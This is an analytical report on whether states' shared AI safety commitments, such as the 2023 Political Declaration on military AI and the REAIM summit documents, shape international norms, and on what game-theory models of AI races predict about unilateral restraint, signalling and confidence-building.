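# Do shared AI safety commitments among states shape international norms and military competition?

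## What the commitments say and what would count as an effect

Since 2023, groups of states have issued joint statements on artificial intelligence, some about its use by armed forces and some about the safety of civil systems. A shared commitment is a promise about safe or ethical AI that several states make together, whether or not it is legally binding. A state that has formally endorsed one is an endorsing state, and any other state is an outsider, whether it is a friend or a rival of the endorsing states. Supporters hope that shared commitments will spread, shape global rules and slow military competition in AI. Critics doubt that they change much, and some think they hinder a treaty.

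Most of the commitments are non-binding, so a state that ignores one breaks no international law but risks complaints from the others. How much those complaints matter depends on whether the commitment has become a norm, a standard of conduct that states expect of one another and criticise one another for breaking. Kahn (2024), in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*, places the main military commitment among "confidence-building measures", arrangements such as hotlines and advance notice of troop movements that Cold War rivals used to avoid misreading each other. Kahn expects many such measures together to grow into norms. A list of signatures cannot confirm that forecast. Better evidence would be a case in which a government departed from the standard, other governments objected, and the first felt obliged to explain itself.

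This report discusses two kinds of military AI. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or courses of action to a human who decides. Diplomats focused on autonomous weapons until about 2023, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. Since then they have also discussed decision-support systems, which armed forces have reportedly used in Gaza and Ukraine.

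States have never agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon. The main talks take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), in the 2026 edition of the same yearbook, describes a long argument over the word "identify". India, Japan and Singapore want the definition to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets, partly because looser wording might include guided missiles. Britain, Switzerland and others reply that selecting a target already includes identifying it. The dispute also affects measurement, because a commitment may cover a missile under one definition but not under another.

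### The Political Declaration

Kahn calls the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* the most comprehensive commitment of its kind. The United States drafted it, released it on 16 February 2023 at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague, and issued a revised text that November. The revised text has ten measures, lettered A to J. Under these measures, states should take steps such as legal reviews to keep their military AI within international law, especially international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of systems with serious consequences. States should define each system's use and test the system against that use throughout its life. The people who operate or approve it should have enough training to understand its limits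 and resist "automation bias", the habit of trusting a machine's output without thinking. Each system should also have safeguards for failures, such as a way for operators to switch it off.

All ten measures use the word "should". In a shorter list at the end, endorsing states say they "will" implement the measures, announce their endorsement, release "appropriate information" about what they have done, keep meeting, and try to bring in other countries. At their first meeting, in March 2024, they planned three working groups, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).

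None of the declaration's measures prohibits a weapon, and the text provides for no inspections or penalties, but its scope is very wide. Steene and Jenks (2023) explain in their clause-by-clause commentary, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, that "military AI capabilities" covers payroll, accounting and recruitment software as well as weapons and decision-support systems. Steene is a Pentagon official who helped develop the declaration, and both openly promote it in the paper.

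That breadth is one reason the wording is so loose. Six of the ten measures contain "appropriate" or "appropriately", and the endorsing state decides what is appropriate. Steene and Jenks defend this by arguing that testing should increase with the damage a failure could do. They defend "minimize" in the clause on unintended bias because no one can eliminate such bias, and "unintended" because an army may want some bias, such as promotion software that favours air-defence officers. These are sensible drafting choices, but they allow two states to do very different things and both claim to comply. An outsider could not easily check those claims, because the transparency measure gives access only to a state's own "relevant defense personnel", and Steene and Jenks confirm that it excludes everyone else.

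Little of the content was new in 2023. The Pentagon had adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020, and NATO had followed in 2021 with a similar set. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law, describes the Declaration as an international version of those texts. It also places the Declaration within a dispute over method, in which a clear majority of states in the CCW talks wanted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, while the United States preferred guidance that would help states apply existing law. An official of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the Declaration an attempt to undermine the treaty effort. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) is milder, describing the Declaration as a positive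 signal but inadequate to the danger.

By the end of October 2023, the United States had not announced any endorsing states for its declaration on military use of AI and autonomy. On 1 November, after negotiators had reworked the text, Vice President Kamala Harris announced about thirty. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduces the original twelve points.

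| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Humans keep control of every action critical to a decision on their use | No mention |
| Care by personnel | "appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment" | "appropriate care" |
| Switching systems off | States design the ability into their systems | One example of an "appropriate" safeguard |
| Exports | Future talks should cover exported systems | No mention |
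| Auditing | Methods, data and documentation open to audit | Also transparent, but only to the state's own defence personnel |
| Automation bias | No mention | Training should reduce it |
| Protecting civilians | No mention beyond existing law | States should consider using AI to improve it |

Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, judges all the changes except the nuclear one to be improvements or very minor. That seems generous, because the revision turned the off-switch from something designers must build in into an example, and it cut the only sentence about systems that endorsing states export. Depp also lists the pledge to keep talking among the deletions, but it is still in the closing list of what endorsing states "will" do.

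The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* led with the nuclear clause in February. The clause required little new from the United States, which wrote it, because American policy already contained the same pledge and the United States had made it jointly with Britain and France. Depp attributes the clause's removal to states without nuclear weapons. Many of them want the weapons abolished and think that a rule about how to command them implies that someone may legitimately have them.

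Later events partly bear this out. The document from the second REAIM summit, in Seoul in 2024, restored almost the same wording, adding that it did not prejudice the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons. The third summit's document, agreed in A Coruña in February 2026, omitted the clause again. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from a Singapore school of international studies, attributes the omission to nuclear-armed states not wanting conditions on their arsenals. That would better explain opposition to the legally binding agreement an expert commission had recommended to the summit than opposition to a political statement, since Washington, London and Paris had already made similar statements themselves.

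### The REAIM documents and the civil declarations

The REAIM documents have a looser purpose than the Political Declaration and also address companies, universities and civil society. In the Hague Call to Action of REAIM (2023), participants mostly "recognise" and "invite". One paragraph warns that adopting AI late may put a state at a military disadvantage and that adopting it early may cause accidental harm; another invites states to write national frameworks. The Seoul text, REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), names the Political Declaration as a parallel initiative. According to Dawn's *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in military*, South Korean officials acknowledged the overlap but wanted a forum that no single nation dominated. REAIM's A Coruña text gives the most practical detail, including audit trails, incident reporting and a line that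 decision-support systems should support human judgement and not replace it. The United States and China both endorsed the first document, the United States endorsed the second but China did not, and neither endorsed the third.

More of the rival powers have joined the civil declarations, but these cover a different subject. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the British government, deals with misuse and loss of control of the most capable general-purpose models and contains nothing about military use. China, the United States, India and Israel all joined it. At the latest of these summits, in New Delhi in February 2026, the United States and China again endorsed that summit's declaration, and ThePrint (2026) also lists Russia as a signatory. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026)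 reports that the New Delhi declaration contained no concrete commitments.

### Four possible effects

A commitment could matter in four ways. Endorsing states might change their own conduct, other states might join, its content might be incorporated into global rules, and rivals might restrain their forces. Each effect is generally harder to achieve than the one before because it depends on governments with less reason to cooperate. But the effects need not occur in that order, since a rival could copy a practice without signing anything.

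If the Political Declaration changed the conduct of endorsing states, we would expect them to have set up legal-review offices, senior review boards or test programmes that they had not planned before endorsing it. We would also expect these reviews to occasionally delay a system or send it back. But armed forces have their own reasons to test what they buy, since an unreliable weapon endangers the people who use it. A defence ministry can also publish a policy and go on buying as before, so a new policy is weak evidence unless someone can connect it to a decision.

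Comparing endorsing states with outsiders can also mislead researchers through a selection effect, which means crediting a promise with behaviour that its signatories would have shown anyway. Suppose endorsing states check their military software for unintended bias more often than outsiders do. Paragraph D of the Declaration calls for such checks, but Steene and Jenks trace it to the Pentagon's earlier principles and point out that NATO's version is very similar. American and allied forces had promised the checks two or three years before the Declaration, and they signed it in large numbers partly because it matched those promises. The difference between the two groups could have been just as large without the Declaration. Depp similarly complains that when those who already agree hold talks, they merely write down an existing norm.

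Comparing each state's behavior before and after it endorsed a commitment helps to identify an effect, as does looking at endorsing states that previously had no such policy. A commitment that records existing practices may still have an effect by making them harder to abandon. Evidence of this would appear only if a new government or a war gave an endorsing state a reason to abandon them.

New endorsements are easy to count, but states may have different reasons for signing. If the commitment itself attracted them, previously uncommitted states should endorse it and then change their policies to some extent. A state might equally sign to please an ally. Depp urges Washington to concentrate on Norway, an important NATO ally, and the Philippines, where it hopes to base autonomous systems. A signature obtained on those grounds would be better evidence about the alliance than about AI. The text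 may also have been changed to suit the signatories. The Declaration lost its nuclear clause and its firm demand for an off-switch during the months in which it went from no announced endorsers to about thirty.

In February 2026, the United States and China stayed out of the A Coruña document, which covers audit trails and incident reports, but about two weeks later both endorsed a vaguer one in New Delhi. In Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a UN disarmament researcher says some governments were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies. The pattern fits the idea that winning broad membership means giving up content. The comparison is only suggestive, because the A Coruña text was military and the New Delhi one civil, and RSIS also blames worsening relations between the United States and Europe.

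An effect on global rules would most obviously appear as wording that passes from the commitment into a UN resolution, a CCW text or a treaty. Matching wording is not enough to show influence, however. The February 2023 draft and the Seoul document both contain the nuclear sentence, but so does the joint statement by the United States, Britain and France, so the first two may have drawn on a common source. Showing influence would also require evidence of who proposed the words, what they cited, and which states accepted them after earlier refusing. A commitment could instead hinder new rules. If Stop Killer Robots is right, the Declaration's main effect on global rules would be to prevent a treaty, though the CCW's consensus rule could prevent one on its own.

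Restraint by rivals is the effect that would bear most directly on military competition. It would occur if a rival outside the commitment cancelled a system, delayed it, or put a human back into its chain of decision because others had bound themselves. But a rival might also do any of these things because the technology does not work yet, the money has run out, or commanders dislike a weapon they cannot control. A rival may also announce restraint for diplomatic credit and carry on in secret, which is harder to detect with AI than with missiles or ships. An analyst cannot tell from a photograph of a drone whether its software waits for an operator's approval before it attacks, and an update can change that overnight. The persuasive case would be a rival that gave up something its forces wanted and could field, with records from inside its government showing that the commitment was a factor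 in the decision.

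## What models of a race predict when one side commits to safety

Governments rarely publish their reasons for holding back a weapon, so researchers also study the question with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices. Most of their models describe a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most of the mental work that people do, or superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability. The models apply less well to drones and targeting software.

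*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that later authors still start from. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has some level of skill and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the "enmity" between the teams, so at the maximum enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

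Suppose skill varies between 0 and 1, and no team knows any team's skill, including its own. Under the model's formulas, two teams at maximum enmity face a 50% chance of disaster, and five such teams face an 80% chance. If the two teams halve their enmity, the risk falls to zero, because winning is no longer worth the extra danger. If they stay at maximum enmity but know each other's skill, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a team with a narrow lead has to cut safety to stay ahead.

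Armstrong and colleagues' model implies what would happen if only one team promised full safety, though they did not study this case. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3, both teams know this, and enmity is at its maximum. Without a promise, the leader wins with a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the leader commits to full safety, the other team can overtake by cutting its own safety level to just under 0.7, and the chance of disaster falls to about 30%. The promise makes everyone safer but causes the leader to lose the race, so a leader with these preferences would not make it.

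That result depends partly on the model's assumption that a disaster does no harm beyond depriving the winner of the prize. In later models, a disaster can do more harm than the race is worth, which can make a promise worthwhile.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from a study. Two states each choose Careful or Fast. The winner of the race gets 10 and the loser gets 0. If both make the same choice, each has a 1/2 chance of winning, but a Fast state beats a Careful one 3/4 of the time. When a Fast state wins, there is a 10% chance of a disaster in which both states get −D instead.

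A state that races alone therefore wins with probability 3/4, and each win is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × D on average. The other payoffs follow the same way.

| A state's own choice and its rival's | Average payoff | At D = 10 | At D = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Careful | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Fast against a Careful rival | 6.75 − 0.075D | 6 | 3.75 |
| Both Fast | 4.5 − 0.1D | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Careful against a Fast rival | 2.5 − 0.075D | 1.75 | −0.5 |

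At D = 10, the two states face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by choosing Fast whatever the rival does, getting 6 instead of 5 against a Careful rival and 3.5 instead of 1.75 against a Fast one. Both therefore race and get 3.5, although each would have got 5 if both had chosen Careful.

At D = 40, each state does better with care if it expects the other to take care (5 against 3.75), and better by racing if it expects the other to race (0.5 against −0.5). This is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt.

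The game changes from one type to the other at a D of about 23, where 6.75 − 0.075D equals 5. It changes again at D = 80, above which Careful is the better reply even to a Fast rival.

Suppose one state binds itself to Careful and its rival believes it. If D is below 23, the rival races anyway, and at D = 10 the promise halves the committed state's payoff from 3.5 to 1.75. If D is above 80, the rival would have been careful without the promise. The promise can change the rival's choice only when D is between about 23 and 80, by assuring a rival that expected a race that it can safely hold back.

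In practice, a rival will only partly believe a promise. At D = 40, it should choose Careful if it thinks the promise is more than 44% likely to be sincere. That threshold rises to about 92% at D = 25 and falls to about 15% at D = 60. So a vague promise may be enough when both sides fear a very bad disaster, but even a fairly convincing one may fail when they fear it less.

A promise alone also gives a rival little evidence of sincerity. At D = 40, a state that intends to race still wants its rival to be careful, because it gets 3.75 from racing alone and 0.5 if both race. It would therefore make the same promise as a sincere state. The rival would learn more from a costly signal, which is an act that a state intending to race would lose too much by performing.

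A conditional promise can lead both states to choose care even in the prisoner's dilemma. If a state at D = 10 could bind itself to match its rival's choice, the rival would get 5 from care and 3.5 from racing, so it would choose care. But the first state would have to see the rival's choice in time to respond, and would then have to give up the payoff of 6 it could get by racing against a careful rival. The Political Declaration contains no such condition, as its endorsing states are meant to take its measures whatever outsiders do.

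### Which dilemma do states face?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, then racing to build it is a bad idea. People who want the United States to race usually start from the same premise but conclude that no state can risk coming second. Katzke and Futerman give three reasons not to race. First, a nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its ability to retaliate would have a reason to attack the project before it succeeded. Second, gaining such a large advantage would require very fast progress, leaving little time to learn how to control the system. Third, a state that did keep control would have given a few of its own people enough power to overthrow its government.

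Katzke and Futerman conclude that informed states would rather both hold back than both race, which makes the situation a trust dilemma. In their sample payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

They chose the numbers only to illustrate the game, though. They also describe a case in which a state that cares only about survival still races. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control, and that if it abstains there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad. Building seems less risky, so it builds. Fear of disaster is therefore not enough to restrain a state that is pessimistic about its rival.

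Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, reach the opposite conclusion. They define a state's security as its own AI capability minus the product of a "rivalry coefficient" and its rival's capability. If work on keeping AI aligned with human intentions slows the growth of capability, each state gains by cutting that work to the minimum whatever the other does, which they call a prisoner's dilemma.

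However, the formula has no term for a disaster, and this is the main reason it predicts that states will cut safety. Since a state controls only its own capability, it would cut safety even if the rivalry coefficient were zero. If both states gain the same amount of capability, racing leaves them less secure only when the coefficient is above 1. Catalini and colleagues justify the omission by arguing that domination by a rival is an immediate risk and misaligned AI a future one. Governments may well think that way, but then the prisoner's dilemma comes from an assumption about what they care about.

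The two papers disagree mainly about how large D, the cost of a disaster, is relative to the prize. Work from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, falls between them. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that choose between a baseline programme and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. They tend to accelerate when the benefits of being first exceed the risks they perceive. When the perceived costs are larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly finds that conditions for cooperation could appear once the model includes risks that build up over time.

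A more pessimistic paper, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), describes a "suicide region" in which states race even though they expect to lose by it. It dismisses voluntary pause agreements because they leave the payoffs unchanged. That is a good objection if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, but a race in which both states lose is not always a prisoner's dilemma. In the worked example at D = 60, each state loses 1.5 when both race, and neither can do better by slowing down alone. If each state believed the other's promise to slow down, the race would still end without any change to the payoffs, because each was racing only out of fear of the other.

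If the payoffs need to change, states would have to add rewards or penalties. Catalini and colleagues propose that democracies admit AI services to their markets only if suppliers can prove the services are safe. Suppose such a coalition could penalize any state that chose Fast. At D = 10, a penalty above 1 would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, and a penalty above 1.75 would make Careful the better choice whatever the other state did. None of the military commitments includes such a penalty, and losing export customers would probably matter less to an army than to a software company.

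### When one state is ahead

Unlike the worked example, which treats the two states as equals, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which one state can be ahead. Each state can race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pause to focus entirely on safety. A state that pauses can still win later, but its chances fall if the other races. The model shows how bad a loss of control must be, compared with the value of a safe win, before a state does better by pausing. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

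Their formulas give each state one threshold that applies if its rival pauses and a higher one that applies if its rival races. The table shows some results. Except where noted, the winner takes everything and the states are fairly certain about what it takes to build superintelligence. A threshold of 2 means losing control must be at least twice as bad as a safe win is good.

| State | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
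|---|---|---|
| One of two equals | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| One of two equals, where the loser keeps 30% of the prize | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| One of two equals, with twice the technological uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Leader with an 88% chance of winning | Always | 1.4 |
| Laggard with a 12% chance of winning | 3.6 | 16.4 |

A leader gains little from extra speed because it will probably win anyway, so it pauses more readily than the laggard. If the cost is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses even when the laggard races, so the laggard races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". The leader's promise to pause has no effect here because the laggard already expects the leader to pause. The laggard pauses too only if the cost is above 3.6.

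When the cost is below 1.4, it is the laggard's promise that matters. The laggard prefers to race whatever the leader does, while the leader prefers to match the laggard's choice. At a cost of 1, the laggard expects a payoff of 0.12 if both pause and −0.05 if both race, so it would gain by committing to pause if the leader believed the commitment. If the United States is ahead of China in the relevant systems, this suggests that an American promise would affect the race less than a Chinese one.

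Roussel and colleagues think a pause is becoming more likely because people now expect uncontrolled AI to do more harm. Their evidence includes expert warnings, opinion polls and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration. But American polls are weak evidence of how leaders in Beijing judge the danger, and governments may have signed the declaration because they were already worried.

A leader has more options in the economists Fudenberg and Koh's (2026) model, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where two firms can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. Whenever the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits.

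The firms can settle into a pattern that Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. The leader slows down or stops while the follower races to catch up, and once they are level, both advance only as fast as safety knowledge does. Which pattern is stable depends on how dangerous it is to keep racing when AI has just caught up with safety knowledge. Only racing is stable if the danger is low, and only pacing if it is high. At intermediate levels of danger both are stable, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

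In one of their numerical examples, safety knowledge advances at half a firm's top speed and the danger is in this middle range. A leader slows down until its rival catches up, then resumes racing because the rival is still racing. It earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial rate of profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. The loss is only about 1.5%, but a leader that is sure its rival will never slow down has no reason to accept it. When the danger is high, a leader gains from a brief slowdown even against such a rival. Faster progress in safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because racing then gives less of an advantage.

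Fudenberg and Koh write only that their results "might" apply to competition between the United States and China. The middle range probably does apply, since it depends on a disaster that would hurt both sides, and the worked example has one too. The leader's patience is harder to apply to states, because a firm that waits for its competitor loses some profit, while a government that waits lets a rival's forces catch up, which it may fear more than an accident.

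Profits also differ from military power because equal progress makes both firms in the model richer, but two armies that improve equally may be no more secure than before. Reducing the shared gain in the model's equations makes pacing stable at lower levels of danger, while racing remains stable up to the same level as before. Expectations would therefore decide the outcome over a wider range of danger for military rivals than for firms, and promises could affect the outcome in more cases if the rivals could believe them.

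### What rivals can see

Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals' progress makes a race more dangerous, because a leader who knows a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. Fudenberg and Koh instead study information about whether a rival has stopped. They find that it often helps, because learning that a rival has stopped gives the leader a reason to stop too.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose when to stop developing a technology and cannot restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, there is a limit to how far they will push the technology, because a firm near that limit knows that its rival will stop too if it does. If they find out too slowly, there are also outcomes in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

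The outcome also depends on how much the firms trust each other. If each firm suspects strongly enough that the other will never stop, every stable outcome ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may either stop at once or race until disaster. In that case, small gains in detection speed can make matters worse before larger gains improve them, since a firm that will quickly learn of its rival's stop is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that this model too may apply to states.

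Their pacing model adds a different kind of secrecy, in which a firm's newest AI stays hidden until the firm deploys it. A firm that abandons pacing can build a lasting lead during that delay, so in part of the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. Armies usually hide more than companies do, and they may not reveal a system until a war. The Political Declaration does little to shorten the delay, since its transparency measure excludes other states.

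Inspections might help, but they can also expose secrets useful in an attack. Katzke and Futerman draw on earlier research to argue that arms control works best when the military version of a technology looks different from the civilian one and the technology is not spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. They think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, since it would need enormous data centres that other states could see. They concede that this could change if developers learned to train such a system across many smaller sites.

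Ordinary AI meets neither condition, and Katzke and Futerman conclude that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. They suggest separate agreements for narrow systems such as autonomous drones. Their optimism is therefore harder to apply to the Political Declaration, which covers uses from weapons to payroll software. But the Declaration's commitments are less demanding than arms control. A state can test its weapons and train their operators without giving up any weapons, so its rivals have less to fear from an undetected breach.

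### What the models leave out

Most of these models assume that both sides agree about how bad a disaster would be. Abraham and colleagues give their two countries the same information and the same view of the risks, and Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs for future work. A promise can fail to prevent a race when the two sides disagree. If one state puts D at 40 in the worked example and its rival puts it at 10, the rival races whatever the first state promises. If the first state knows this, it races too, because it gets 0.5 by racing and −0.5 by holding back.

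This also suggests that joint declarations can be useful even if they include little about conduct. If a statement about shared dangers led a sceptical government to raise its estimate of D from 10 to 40, that government's problem would change from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma. Abraham and colleagues similarly expect countries to keep accelerating until they have ways to coordinate based on a common understanding of the risks.

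Most of the models also have only two players. When two states promise to be careful, a third may take advantage of both, and Roussel and colleagues expect that adding states would make a pause harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues found, however, that extra teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than cutting corners. The winner is then more likely to be skilled enough to take precautions and still win. The models are even less useful for studying the many endorsing states that are not in the race. These states could still criticise the racers or refuse to buy from them, but a two-player game doesn't include those actions.

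Military AI also differs from superintelligence in who suffers when it fails. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests language models' choices in strategic scenarios, presents autonomous weapons as a prisoner's dilemma and adopting safe practices as a stag hunt. These labels are assumptions, not evidence about real states, but the distinction is plausible. A state may gain a lot from having a weapon its rival lacks, but very little from skipping tests on that weapon.

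A faulty drone will also usually harm its own side or nearby civilians before it harms a distant rival. If only the Fast winner suffers the disaster in the worked example, the range in which a promise matters shrinks from 23–80 to 23–40. A careful state is no longer harmed by its rival's accident, so it has less reason to race when it expects its rival to race. Accidents that could start a war between the two sides are closer to the original example, in which both suffer the disaster.

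Some races may pose no dilemma. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a laboratory test of a race game, uses payoffs under which two players who both cut safety earn more in each round than two careful players. Mutual caution is the better policy over the whole game only when the accumulated risk of losing everything exceeds about 13%. Two governments in such a race that put the risk below that level would gain nothing by promising mutual restraint.

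The models may also exaggerate the disadvantage of being careful. In most of them, safety slows a state down or reduces its chance of winning, but testing can also reveal faults that would have made a weapon useless in battle. If a Fast state in the worked example beat a Careful one 60% of the time instead of 75%, the range of D in which a promise matters would shrink to between about 7 and 12.5. At 55%, the range would disappear and Careful would be the better choice at any D, so outsiders would be careful even without a promise from anyone else.

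## How restraint by some states could change others

In the game models, one state's promise matters only if it changes what a rival expects. But a government might also adopt a practice of restraint because its neighbours have, because it wants fewer accidents, or because an ally or arms supplier insists on it. Scholars have also described how the opposite could happen. Promises may tempt rivals to speed up, and armies may weaken a standard through the way they use their weapons.

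### Imitation and criticism

The standard account of how norms spread is a three-stage model that the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink published in 1998. In the first stage, campaigners and a few sympathetic governments persuade others that some conduct is wrong. When enough states agree, a "norm cascade" begins, in which governments adopt the norm even if nobody at home is asking for it, because they want other states' approval or want to belong. Other governments praise those that conform and criticise, or sometimes punish, those that don't. In the last stage, people follow the norm without thinking about it.

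Finnemore and Sikkink's main example is women's suffrage. The campaign began in 1848, and by 1930 only twenty states, about a third of all states at the time, had given women the vote, all under strong pressure from campaigners at home. About 48 more followed in the next twenty years, some without such pressure. The campaign to ban landmines had won over about a third of states by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. They infer that a cascade rarely starts before a third of states have adopted the norm.

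By that one-third measure, a norm on military AI would need about 65 of the UN's 193 members. Horowitz (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that sixty states have endorsed the Political Declaration, but the suffrage count included only states that had changed their voting laws, a much bigger step than signing a statement. The threshold is also rough. Finnemore and Sikkink could not predict when a norm would tip, and both of these norms succeeded, so they do not show how many others stalled after a third of states had adopted them.

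A norm's content also affects whether it spreads. Finnemore and Sikkink report arguments that clear rules spread more easily than vague ones, and that campaigns are most effective against direct bodily harm to innocent people. A ban on weapons that select their own human targets fits that description much better than the Political Declaration, which is wide in scope and loosely worded.

Some states also matter more than others. In this model, a state is critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. A landmine ban, for example, needs the support of some of the countries that make landmines. For military AI, the critical states would be those building the most advanced systems. *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (Bode and Huelss, 2018) listed the United States, China, Israel, South Korea and Russia among the main developers of autonomous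 weapons. If most of them reject a norm, it may bind only states that have little to give up.

The United States, Russia and China opposed the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, but the norms against both weapons spread quickly anyway. Petrova, who studied the two treaties, argues that great-power opposition can even help a norm spread when campaign groups and leading states are working hard for it. This is encouraging for supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons, but less so for supporters of the Political Declaration, which a great power wrote and campaigners oppose.

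If a cascade had begun, governments facing no domestic campaign would be signing up, and those staying out would feel they had to explain why. It would count against the theory if endorsing states could drop out without complaint.

### Reassurance

A commitment that never becomes a norm could still help by convincing a rival that it has less to fear. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study an extreme case, in which other countries fear that the United States will use far superior AI to threaten their survival, and might attack first to prevent it. They ask how the United States could credibly promise not to use AI this way. They sort costly signals into four kinds, according to when the state incurs the cost and whether its later conduct changes that cost.

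| Kind of signal | When the state pays | Does its later conduct change the cost? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public pledge that voters or allies would punish it for breaking |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | The expense of mobilising troops |
| Instalment cost | Later | No | The upkeep of a military base abroad |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, it recovers some of the cost by keeping its word | Assets held in escrow, which it forfeits if it breaks its word |

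In Patell and Guest's case, sunk and instalment costs are of little use as signals. An aggressive government would accept them too, because it gains even more than a restrained one from avoiding an attack while it builds up its advantage. This may not hold in ordinary arms competition, where a state gains less by cheating. In the earlier worked example, a state that secretly put the cost of a disaster at 10 would gain 2.5 by fooling its rival into taking care. A sincere state that put it at 40 would gain 4.5 by winning its rival's trust, so only the sincere state would accept an upfront cost of 3.

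The Political Declaration requires no obvious sacrifice that would signal restraint to rivals. Even expensive testing is a weak signal because, as the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) points out, it also produces more effective weapons. A rival would learn more if an endorsing state gave up something its forces wanted, such as the freedom to send autonomous ships into disputed waters.

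The Declaration constrains participating governments a little because it is public. Patell and Guest treat private assurances as cheap talk, meaning statements that prove little because the speaker gives up nothing by making them. A government that breaks a public pledge may lose the trust of its voters and of other states, but only if they notice the breach and care about it. The Declaration's loose wording and limited transparency make breaches hard to notice, and voters may not mind if their leader breaks a promise to an adversary and the country comes out ahead.

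All this gets harder over time. A penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a state once it has become much stronger, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A government's intentions can also change, often because different people take office, which they call the type shift problem. The United States, for example, drafted the Declaration under one president and did not join the A Coruña document under another.

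They answer that a rival does not need to be certain the promise will be kept. It may doubt that AI can deliver a decisive advantage, that the United States will get one, or that Washington would use it to threaten other countries' survival. Each doubt reduces the reassurance it needs, and several weak measures together might be enough, particularly if it expects to catch up before long. This argument works best when the alternative is a war, which a government needs strong reasons to start. A rival deciding whether to continue a drone programme risks much less by distrusting the promise, so it would probably want better evidence before trusting it.

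The best confirmation that a signal of restraint had worked would be internal records showing that a rival's planners saw less of a threat afterward. Those planners may be watching companies as well as ministries. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, as a sign of American state power. A promise that binds only the government may not reassure people who think this way.

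### Preventing accidents

Rivals who distrust each other can still want to avoid a war that neither chose. In *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020) proposed confidence-building measures to manage this risk. CNAS later listed possible measures and the drawbacks of each. Such measures usually involve sharing information, admitting observers, setting rules for encounters between forces, or limiting what forces may do. Horowitz and Kahn both count the Political Declaration as a confidence-building measure, though it mostly involves sharing information and sets no rules for encounters.

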